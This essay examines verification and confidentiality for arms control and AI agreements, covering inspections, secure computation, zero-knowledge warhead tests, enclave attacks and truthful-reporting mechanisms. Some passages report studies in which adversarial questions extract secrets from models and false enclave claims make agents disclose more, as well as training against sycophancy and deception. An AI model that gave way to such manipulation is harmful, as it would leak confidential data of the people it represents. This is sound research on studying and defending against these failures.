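The great powers between the world wars managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check compliance without inspections. Limits on armies or air forces would have needed intrusive inspections, because a country with conscription could expand its army fast and factories could quickly switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain opposed these inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. That would have helped its enemies and also damaged its alliance with France, which would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

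During the Cold War, satellites could monitor missiles in fixed silos, much as spies had monitored battleships, and the superpowers agreed to limits in the SALT I talks after similar talks had failed in 1964. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller mobile missiles covered by the later Intermediate Nuclear Forces (INF) talks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms at its own sites. In the second round, negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. The sensor is a case of the tool in the example that halves exposure, and it helped make a treaty possible.

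The INF talks also show that governments may exaggerate the danger of inspections. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. An outside observer who saw only the refusal could not have known whether the generals were protecting security or avoiding embarrassment.

A neutral monitor could in principle report only whether each side complied, but the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives reason to doubt that such monitors stay neutral. Partial monitoring is sometimes enough. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a gap, but Coe and Vaynman pointed out that Iran might have rejected a deal that included access to those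 bases.

### The same trade-off in AI

The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. Daley used a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who asked how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have few other uses. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. In the example above, the monitoring that A needs rises above 0.6 if military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the exposure cost rises above 20 if the technology is widely used in industry. Both conditions apply to biotechnology, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, though disputes over export controls and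 commercial confidentiality also played a part.

Daley placed large AI data centres between these cases. They are easy to spot, but a single cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

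Better monitoring technology can make this worse. The AI systems that detect a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's research schedule from routine compliance reports, especially when they combine these reports with satellite images and hiring data. Suppose better analysis reduces the monitoring that A needs from 0.6 to 0.5, but lets A learn so much more from the data that B's loss from exposure rises from 10 to 24 times the monitoring level. B's total loss then rises from 6 to 12, which rules out the deal that the privacy tool had made possible. B must also consider what a future system might learn from data that A stores today.

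Daley described a loop in which fear of espionage leads a country to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. He proposed making monitoring "filterable", meaning that the inspected party could confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and the technology would separate the answer about compliance from everything else. Cryptographic methods that reveal an answer but not the data behind it could do some of this. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considered it conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state.

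### Revealed limits and lost insurance

Parties can lose by revealing their limits to each other even when nobody is watching or inspecting them. Suppose a seller would take as little as $60 for something a buyer values at $100. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near $80. A buyer who learns the seller's limit can offer $61.

Revealing a limit can do harm even after talks fail. If the buyer can pay at most $50 this year and the seller will take no less than $60, an honest exchange of limits shows at once that no deal is possible, which saves time. But if the buyer's budget rises to $100 next year, the buyer will still know that the seller would take $60. A seller who expects this will exaggerate or stay silent, and some good deals will fail. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may likewise hide its military strength even when hiding it leads to war, because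 an enemy that knew about the strength would prepare for it. Japan, for example, kept its war plan secret in 1904.

Accurate information can also prevent an agreement if it arrives too early. This is called the Hirshleifer effect, after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. Suppose a court will award a patent worth $100 million to one of two companies, with equal chances. Both dislike risk, so they plan to sign a contract under which the winner pays the loser half, guaranteeing each $50 million. If the ruling leaks before they sign, the winner has no reason to share. Each company's expected payoff before the ruling is $50 million with or without the contract, but without it one company gets everything and the other gets nothing. If a company's satisfaction equals the square root of its payoff in millions of dollars, the contract gives each company about 7.1, while the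 gamble gives an average of only 5. Before the ruling, both companies would therefore prefer that nobody learn it until they have signed a binding contract, after which a leak would do no harm.

Some AI agreements may depend on this kind of uncertainty. Daley thought mutual monitoring was most plausible while neither the United States nor China could be sure that a temporary lead would last. If they compared their programmes precisely before signing anything, one of them might become convinced that it was going to win. Committing first and measuring afterwards would be safer, provided the commitment would hold if one side found out that it was ahead.

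### Open terms and private talks

People who are absent from a negotiation need some protection from those who are present. Governments in disputes at the World Trade Organization first consult in private, and evidence suggests that this makes a settlement more likely. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that privacy also lets them strike deals that disadvantage other countries. Counting every settlement as a success would miss that harm, and would make a secret cartel a success too. In Stasavage's model, openness leads to posturing but also gives voters a chance to punish a representative who has acted against their interests.

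In 1918 Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", meaning that both the terms and the negotiations should be public. The title of Fingleton and Raith's working paper keeps the public terms but rejects the public negotiations. That is a reasonable starting point for agreements between rivals, because publishing the terms exposes a bad deal without showing the public every concession made to reach it. Compliance should be visible enough to deter cheating, and the parties should reveal their capabilities only as far as checking compliance requires.

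If the public sees the terms only after they bind everyone, it can complain about a bad deal but cannot stop it. Negotiators can prevent this by publishing a complete draft, including any side agreements, while legislators or shareholders can still reject it. The negotiators will then face some of the public pressure they had avoided, but over a finished text that both sides have accepted.

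## Computing on secrets: private computation, zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves

An inspector who needs one fact about a laboratory usually has to see many others as well. Privacy-preserving computation methods produce an agreed answer from secret inputs without revealing those inputs. A buyer and a seller could learn whether a deal is possible without learning each other's limits, and a state could check a rival's compliance without seeing how the rival's laboratories work. Some methods rely on mathematics, while others require the parties to trust a chip's manufacturer.

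### Adding up secret numbers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result while each keeps its own input secret. Suppose three AI companies want to know how many chips they own in total without telling each other their own figures. A has 120 thousand chips, B has 300 thousand and C has 250 thousand. They agree to count in thousands and keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 1,120 counts as 120.

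Each company splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 999, and chooses the third so that the shares add up to its figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two companies.

| | Share A holds | Share B holds | Share C holds | Sum (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's figure** | 417 | 862 | 841 | 120 |
| **B's figure** | 655 | 90 | 555 | 300 |
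| **C's figure** | 38 | 709 | 503 | 250 |
| **Column total (last three digits)** | 110 | 661 | 899 | 670 |

Each company then adds the three shares it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers, 110, 661 and 899, add up to 1,670, and the last three digits, 670, are the true total. B has seen one share of A's figure. That share was 862, and it was equally likely to be 862 whatever A's figure was.

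The answer can still reveal a secret. If A and B pool their figures, they can subtract their combined 420 from the total of 670 and find that C has 250. No protocol can prevent this, because C's figure follows from the total and the figures A and B already have.

The protocol also accepts false figures. If A enters 20 instead of 120, everyone sees a total of 570, and only A knows that the true total is 670. The secrecy that protects honest companies also prevents B and C from comparing A's figure with satellite photographs of its data centres, as they might have done if A had announced it openly.

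### Learning only whether a deal exists

In the previous section's example, a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would take as little as $60. The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how two parties can compare such numbers without revealing them. The usual technique today is the garbled circuit. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes its use by two companies comparing their customers.

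In the simplest case, the parties want to know only whether both would accept a single price, such as $80. Each has a secret yes or no, and the result is "deal" only if both answers are yes.

The seller lists the four possible pairs of answers with the result of each. It makes up a random key for each answer that each party could give, and locks each result with the two keys for its pair. It shuffles the four locked results and sends them to the buyer, along with the key for the seller's own answer. That key is a random number, so the buyer cannot tell whether it stands for yes or no. The buyer gets the key for its own answer through oblivious transfer, a procedure in which the seller offers both keys, the buyer receives one, and the seller cannot tell which. The buyer's two keys open exactly one of the four results, which the buyer shares with the seller. To compare two full limits, the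 parties chain many such steps together, so that each locked result contains a key for the next step.

If the buyer can pay only $50 this year, both parties learn that no deal is possible. The buyer can infer that the seller wants more than $50, but not that the seller would take $60, so the seller reveals much less than if both had stated their limits openly.

A dishonest buyer could get round this by running the comparison repeatedly with false limits. If the seller's limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 128, seven comparisons that each halve the remaining range will find it. The parties therefore need to restrict the number of attempts or make a positive answer binding. Whether they enter their true limits depends on how the procedure sets the price, which is a question of mechanism design.

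Comparing two numbers this way takes little computing power, but larger computations take much more. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites an MPC system that needs about five minutes to produce one token with a language model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. MPC is therefore practical for sums, comparisons and sealed bids, but not for having a language model read a contract.

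### Comparing warheads without looking at them

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, secretly choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in each of its two buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts. If both buckets now hold 4,742 marbles, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot tell how many of the marbles came from the bags. If Alice had rigged one pair, it would have escaped Bob's check only one time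 in ten.

The three researchers turned this into a full inspection method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the host country must not reveal its design. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a bank of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the detector counts would normally form a picture of the inside.

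The host prevents this by preloading the detectors with the picture's complement. Suppose the parties agree that every detector should end at a count of 1,200. If the detector behind one part of a genuine warhead would register 500 neutrons, the host preloads it with 700. A genuine warhead then brings it to 1,200, like every other detector, give or take random noise of about 35. A fake that lets 650 neutrons through to that detector brings it to 1,350.

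A cheating host could prepare a second preload of 550 to match the fake. The inspector therefore randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps because it came from a deployed missile. With one fake and one reference, the host has an even chance that the preloads match the objects, and a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of passing five independent rounds.

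Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version with seven detectors and tested it on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. They could confirm that a pattern matched without learning what it was, and could detect significant differences. They also calculated that if the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, a host that presented nine fakes among ten objects would escape with probability 1/10 + (0.1 × 9/10) = 0.19. The inspector would therefore catch it 81% of the time, far above the 20% that removed the incentive to cheat in the earlier example.

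In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories identified two weaknesses in the test. It shows only that the objects are alike, so all of them could be empty containers unless the inspector has another reason to trust the reference warhead and has kept watch over it ever since. A failed test also reveals part of the preload, and so part of the design. Philippe and colleagues regarded this as a deterrent to cheating, but an honest host could suffer the same leak if the warhead was slightly out of position.

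Zero-knowledge proofs also exist for ordinary computations. A company could prove that the entries in its secret records add up to less than an agreed limit, but the proof would not show that the records were complete.

### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs known code on data that the processor's owner cannot read. It can run almost any program, including an AI model. In benchmarks that Duddu and He cited, enclaves slowed programs by less than 7%, while MPC takes minutes per token.

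Before sending a secret to an enclave, a party needs to know that the chip is genuine and runs the agreed program. A process called attestation establishes both. The party sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a hash of its program and signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key protected by the hardware. The party checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program it has reviewed. The random number shows that the signature is not a copy of an old one. The party can then send its data, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

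Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves separate who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Rivals who do not trust each other may both trust Intel or Nvidia, although a Chinese ministry might not trust either company.

### Showing an idea without losing it

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described why inventors struggle to sell ideas. Buyers will not pay for an idea before they see it, and they do not need to pay afterwards. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help, but to enforce them the inventor has to detect the theft and then win in court.

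Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, proposed letting two AI agents negotiate inside a secure enclave. An inventor gives an idea to one agent, and an investor gives the other a budget it may not exceed. The first agent can show the second everything. If both accept a price, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the session.

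Suppose the idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. In an ordinary negotiation, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 40, and the investor gets 0. Inside the enclave, the agents can split the extra 60 equally, which gives the inventor 70 and the investor 30.

A zero-knowledge proof would do this job badly, because the buyer has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagined a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the hidden item can lift 10,000 pounds, but discovers after paying that it is an elephant. Proof that something is possible can also be valuable in itself. For example, confirmation during the Second World War that a nuclear chain reaction worked would have helped every rival programme.

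The enclave must be worth more to its operators intact than broken into. Stephenson and colleagues suggested dividing the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each theft has an independent chance p of detection, nobody notices with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and each thief gains ω/k, where ω is the value of the secret. Otherwise each pays a penalty C. Theft does not pay if

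ω ≤ kC[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With a penalty of $10 million and a 50% chance of detection, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $10 million, and three providers can hold a secret worth up to $210 million. If the chance of detection is only 5%, the limit for three providers falls to about $5 million.

### What could break the secrecy

The low figure looks more realistic since October 2025, when researchers announced the attack described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard to observe the encrypted data passing between them. Server enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so an attacker can build a dictionary of what the encrypted blocks mean. This let the researchers extract a key that Intel's attestations depend on. With that key they could forge attestations for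 programs running with no protection, and pass Nvidia's checks by presenting an attestation from a different computer. They also extracted secret keys from programs inside AMD's enclaves.

Chuang and colleagues' equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier estimates for such equipment were about $170,000. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The new attack works with DDR5, which current servers use, and Chuang and colleagues reported that Intel cannot fix existing processors with a software update.

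AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no countermeasures, because the company does not design its enclaves to resist physical attacks. Schneier's reply to this kind of argument was that enclaves are supposed to guard against exactly that kind of access. Rivals would certainly need that protection, because if the enclave is in A's building, A has all the access it wants and little fear of detection. Some blockchain projects now check that a chip is in a secure data centre before they trust it. Two AI companies or governments could keep the machine at a neutral site under joint guard, but they would then have to trust the guards as well as the chip.

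A device on a memory bus can't defeat mathematical methods, but a better algorithm could defeat some of them. This is a real concern now that AI systems produce new results in cryptography and complexity theory. The sum of shares in the chip example does not depend on any problem being hard to solve, so even unlimited computing power could not recover A's figure from one share, provided the shares travelled by a safe route. The warhead test depends on physics and random choice. Garbled circuits, ordinary encryption and the signatures used in attestation do assume that certain problems are hard. An algorithm that is faster in theory breaks them only if it solves those particular problems quickly at the key sizes in use, and an attack on short, outdated keys may not extend to longer ones. But a rival could store encrypted messages today and read them after a breakthrough.

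### An AI as the trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues proposed using an AI model in a closed environment as the neutral party that rivals usually lack. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what they may enter and what it may output, and the model keeps no memory afterwards. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely. The model reads the company's code and can output only "YES" or "NO".

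Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* extends this to a confidential auditor. Organisation A wants to assure B of something without showing B its files, so they jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It reports its answers to both sides, along with how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. The operator then deletes A's data from the auditor's servers. In a slowdown of AI development, B could find out whether A had trained any model above the agreed limit without learning anything about A's methods. Forethought considered the most useful versions technically difficult, because they would have to be extremely reliable, and suggested starting with legal and financial audits.

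The auditor's report on its access is the most valuable part of this design, because a bare "NO" could mean either that A complied or that A left out the relevant files. But an auditor that sees only what A supplies cannot discover a data centre missing from A's files, so B would still need chip inventories and satellites to find one.

Putting an AI in the enclave also brings back some of the problems that structural tools are meant to avoid. Attestation can prove which model ran but not whether it is fair, so B has reason to worry if A built it. An open model that neither side built is easier to inspect, but Shumailov and colleagues warned that anyone can then practise attacks on it in advance.

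People can also talk a model into revealing what it should keep secret. Duddu and He gave three small models a private document, then asked questions designed to extract protected details. Without defences, the models disclosed such details in 59% to 100% of cases. Extra training, plus a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked, reduced this to between 1% and 3%. The true rates may be higher, because a copy of the checking model counted the paraphrased leaks and probably missed the same ones. Even at a 2% leak rate, 100 hostile questions would have an 87% chance of producing at least one leak, if leaks are independent.

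An agent may also be wrong about whether it is in an enclave. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the instructions described an unprotected setting and 0.45 when they merely asserted that the agent was in an enclave. A passing attestation raised it only to 0.47, and three models revealed less than they had with the assertion alone. A failed attestation cut disclosure in every model, to an average of 0.09. No real enclave was involved, so a dishonest buyer could have obtained most of the extra disclosure by falsely claiming that there was one. The inventor can avoid this by having ordinary software check the attestation before the agent receives the secret. The budget cap similarly protects the investor, since an agent talked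 into overpaying still cannot spend more than the cap.

### What a liar gains from secrecy

Private computation does little to help a dishonest party persuade anyone. A comparison that returns one word leaves no room for persuasive language, and because the parties agree on the question beforehand, neither can pick whichever fact suits it. A party that chooses what to prove has more freedom to do so, as the seller of the elephant did.

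Lying about the inputs is a more serious problem, and deletion can make it more profitable. Suppose a seller with a worthless invention fools one buyer in ten and gains 50 from each sale. In open talks, the other nine see through the claim and tell others, which costs the seller 10 each time. Lying then earns an average of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4 per buyer. If the enclave erases the record of every failed negotiation, the seller loses nothing when a buyer's agent spots the fraud, and the average rises to 5. The designers could remove this advantage by having the enclave report evidence of fraud even when there is no deal, as Forethought's auditor would report attempts to mislead it. They would have to define fraud narrowly, or a buyer could use false accusations to get information out of the enclave.

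These tools also make secrecy easier to get for people who should not have it. Competitors could use the comparison of limits to fix prices without leaving a record of their talks, and Forethought warned that confidential coordination could help people plan a coup.

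## Mechanisms that make honest reporting the best choice

Private computation can keep a buyer's and a seller's limits secret, but whether they can gain by lying about those limits depends on how the procedure turns their reports into a result. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if reporting the truth is each participant's best choice. Nobody then has to police the reports, because no participant can do better by lying than by telling the truth.

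### A second-price auction

Suppose three companies make sealed bids for an hour on a computing cluster, which is worth $100 to A, $80 to B and $60 to C. If the winner pays its own bid, A would like to bid just over $80, but has to guess what B will bid. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, A wins, pays $80 and gains $20.

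A would gain nothing by lowering its bid to $90, since it would still pay $80. If it bid $75, it would lose to B and miss out on the $20 gain. B would not benefit from raising its bid to $110 either, since it would win but pay $100 for something worth $80 to it. A company's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, which is set by the other bids. An honest bid wins whenever that price is below the bidder's value and loses whenever it is above, so no other bid can do better.

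Being good at predicting what rivals will do therefore gives no advantage. Honesty is the best choice here whatever the others do, so economists call it a dominant strategy. Many bargaining procedures offer a weaker guarantee, that honesty is best for each party as long as the other is honest too.

### What the revelation principle promises

In a simple bargaining game, a buyer and a seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Each side's true limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The seller has a reason to ask for more than its limit, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. In the equilibrium that the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, the seller asks for two-thirds of its limit plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its limit plus $8.33. A seller who would accept as little as $60 asks for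 $65, a buyer who would pay up to $100 offers $75, and they trade at $70.

Now suppose a machine collects both parties' true limits and shades their bids for them. The trade still happens at $70, and neither party has a reason to lie to the machine. If lying to it helped a party, a different bid would have helped that party in the original game, so the original bids would not have been an equilibrium. This is the revelation principle. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) states that any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent procedure in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

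The revelation principle doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the honest version of a game misses every deal that the original missed. It assumes that the parties play the equilibrium and trust the machine with limits they would otherwise hide. It can also fail when the parties bargain over which procedure to use, because an offer may change what the players believe (Pęski 2024).

### The deals that honesty costs

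Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle to prove a limit on bargaining between one buyer and one seller. Suppose neither knows how much the other values the item, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. Then no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade if it must also make honesty an equilibrium, let each party stay out when it expects to lose, and run without outside money.

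A second-price rule can keep both buyer and seller honest, but it requires a subsidy. The buyer pays the seller's reported limit and the seller receives the buyer's, so neither can change its own price by misreporting. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $100, and someone has to cover the $40 difference, which is the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when all values are equally likely, no other fully efficient scheme needs a smaller subsidy on average.

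The size of the loss is easiest to see on a scale from 0 to 1. Let d be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. Positive values of d have density 1 − d, so completing every worthwhile trade would yield an average gain of

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

The best honest procedure that needs no subsidy trades only when d is at least 1/4. Starting the same integral at 1/4 gives 9/64, or about 84% of the full gain. This procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the smallest gains. The same kind of loss would occur if one AI company offered to pay another to delay a training run and neither knew what the delay was worth to the other.

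The theorem does not cover every negotiation. If the buyer's value is always above $80 and the seller's is always below $40, both will always accept a fixed price of $60. Marx (2024) found that bargaining is efficient whoever holds the bargaining power, provided the gap between the ranges is large enough.

### Accept the loss, or tolerate some lying?

Forethought's sketches include an automated negotiation in which each party's AI delegate talks to a neutral mediator. Forethought conceded that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, unless the system's designers give up many good deals. It suggested designing the system so that lies rarely help, gain little, or are hard to time well. In a 2026 discussion of the sketches, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked why designers should tolerate any useful lies. He argued that if no procedure can beat the best honest one, they might as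 well reward full honesty and accept the lost deals. Forethought replied that the theorems behind this argument assume rational play, and real parties may be unable to work out the best lie. It also pointed to reputation and to including more parties and issues in the negotiation.

Dai is right within the theory. Despite the shading, the midpoint game achieves exactly the same 9/64 as the best honest procedure. Dai also doubted a paper offered as evidence that the losses are small in practice, because it allowed only a few possible values for each side. That objection is also sound. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example with two possible values for each side in which a fixed price captures every gain, and showed that this result no longer holds once any value in the range is possible.

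Accepting the loss is hard, however. If the buyer reports $80 and the seller $60, the best honest procedure must declare no deal, even though a price of $70 would suit both. Parties who expect to reopen talks afterwards will shade their reports to prepare for those talks, so they no longer have a reason to be honest. The designer must also know how likely each value is, and the parties must hold correct beliefs about each other.

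A cruder procedure, in which the designer posts a price of $50 and the parties trade if both accept, avoids most of these problems. Honesty is then a dominant strategy. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculated that this price captures 1/8 on the scale above, or 75% of the full gain. The designer needs to know only the average value. If both parties' values come from the same distribution, a price set at that average captures at least half of the possible gain, whatever the distribution.

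The appeal to imperfect reasoning has some support, but the effect can go either way. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studied traders who think only one or two steps ahead, as people often do in experiments with unfamiliar games. In the midpoint game, a one-step trader assumes that the other side names a price at random. Two one-step traders shade their prices so much that they trade only when the gap in their values is at least 1/2, which captures half of the possible gain. (Crawford gives a lower figure, 1/24, which does not fit that gap.) A two-step trader expects a one-step opponent and shades less. Two two-step traders trade when the gap is at least about 1/6 and capture over 90% of the possible gain, more than any honest procedure could. Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level k types*, found that a suitable mechanism can make trade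 between people who reason in these limited ways fully efficient.

Dislike of lying may also encourage honest reporting. In the experiment in *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem*, more people acted on their true information when doing otherwise meant lying to another participant. When people dislike lying, a procedure that rewards lying can still outperform the best procedure that doesn't reward it.

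But tolerating lies favours whoever lies best. Suppose the seller in the midpoint game honestly asks for $60, and the buyer, who would pay $100, expects honesty. The buyer's best offer is two-thirds of that, $66.67. They trade at $63.33 instead of the $80 they would reach if both were honest, so the buyer gains $36.67 and the seller $3.33. Skill at modelling the other side is an advantage again, and capable AI delegates would probably show less of the imperfect reasoning that this approach was meant to use.

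Adding more issues to the bargain helps only sometimes. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that it can lower the cost of getting parties to take part if the assets differ and can substitute for each other, but that a seller who owns several identical assets faces much the same obstacle. Adding parties also works, since the losses shrink as a market grows, but rival states or laboratories can't recruit many equivalent partners. For a single high-stakes deal between parties who distrust each other, the posted price looks like the better choice because neither side can profit from lying, although it gives up an extra 9 percentage points of the possible gain.

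### Rewarding truth that nobody can check

Auctions are used to find out what people want. Finding out what they know is harder because they may not care about the answer. If the truth will come out later, a proper scoring rule can reward accuracy. One such rule gives a forecaster a score equal to the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurs. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of −0.61 if they report 70% and −0.76 if they report 90%.

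When the truth may never come out, peer prediction compares people's answers with one another. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The answer scores

ln(x/y),

where x is the share of people who gave that answer and y is the geometric average of the shares they predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

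Suppose a treaty secretariat asks the staff of a large laboratory whether they have seen a breach. Everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of the staff have seen one, and at first thinks the two figures equally likely. Seeing a breach is evidence for the higher figure, so a witness thinks that figure is 75% likely and predicts that half the staff will say yes. Someone who has seen nothing thinks it is 33% likely and predicts that a third will say yes.

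| Answer | Score if 60% are witnesses | Score if 20% are witnesses | Average score a witness expects | Average score a non-witness expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

If everyone else is honest, both kinds of people do better by telling the truth, even though the secretariat never learns whether there was a breach. The mechanism works because people's own experience leads them to expect their answer to be more common than their colleagues predict.

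Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train a language model to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to adapt its answers to what a user seems to believe. They treated several of the model's responses to the same question as the group of respondents, and did not use the correct answers in training. On true/false questions, the share of answers the model changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

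The theory may not explain this success. Two other scoring rules that also make honesty an equilibrium did not reduce sycophancy, while a simpler rule that rewards rarer answers more did. Mytsyk and colleagues suggested that the larger reward for rare answers caused the reduction. The score also measures the model's beliefs, which may be wrong.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored each model's answer by how much it helped a third model, the "expert", predict another model's answer. If the expert gives that other answer a probability of 20% before seeing the first model's answer and 40% after, the score is ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then retrained it with these scores. The retraining restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Using the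 expert this way worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. However, only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive, and the paper's theorems do not cover models that collude.

Collusion would be a serious problem for the secretariat too. In the version of the truth serum that Mytsyk and colleagues used, the scores always add up to zero, so the staff lose nothing as a group if managers order everyone to answer no.

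### Rings, dishonest organisers and confused bidders

A second-price auction removes A's reason to lie to the auctioneer, but it can also make collusion easier. Suppose A pays B to stay out. C's $60 is now the second-highest bid, so A saves $20. A has no reason to distrust B, because B cannot profit by breaking the agreement: A still bids $100 and would beat B's $80. If winners paid their own bids, A would have to bid about $61 to benefit from the deal, and B could then betray A by bidding $62. Subsidies can also encourage collusion. Under the scheme that charges the buyer the seller's limit and pays the seller the buyer's, the seller could report a limit of $0 and the buyer a limit of $100, and the two could split $100 of the sponsor's money.

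The organiser may also cheat. After seeing bids of $100, $80 and $60, an auctioneer could tell the highest bidder that the second-highest bid was $99, and the bidder would have no way to check. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li called an auction credible if the organiser cannot profit from cheating that bidders would fail to notice. They showed in 2020 that a revenue-maximising auction cannot be credible, finish in a single sealed round and make honesty dominant all at once. If winners pay their own bids, honesty is no longer dominant. An ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder remains, is credible and makes honesty dominant, but it takes many rounds. Another solution is to use private computation to hide the bids from the organiser.

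Bidders also have to see that honesty is best. This takes some thought in a sealed second-price auction, because an honest bid may win nothing while a shaded bid may win at a very low price. A bidder has to compare the two for each possible set of rival bids. In an ascending auction, A only has to notice that leaving at $70 yields nothing and that staying until $100 cannot lead to a loss. Li called such procedures obviously strategy-proof in 2017, and found in experiments that people played honestly more often in an ascending auction than in the sealed version. The problem also occurs in bargaining, where *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports persistent shading and the use of strategies that were never better than the alternatives. Posted prices do well by Li's standard because each party only has to say yes or no.

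### Honest reports under unfair rules

Incentive compatibility does not determine who benefits. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the rules that maximise a broker's profit. The broker charges the buyer the seller's limit plus $50 and pays the seller the buyer's limit minus $50. If the buyer's limit is $90 and the seller's is $10, the buyer pays $60, the seller gets $40 and the broker keeps $20. Neither trader can gain by lying. But they trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $50 above the seller's, and on average the broker takes half of the gains from trade. That leaves the two traders with an average of $4.17 together, compared with $14.06 under the best honest procedure without a broker. An AI mediator run for profit could treat its users this way and still truthfully tell them that honest reporting is their best choice.

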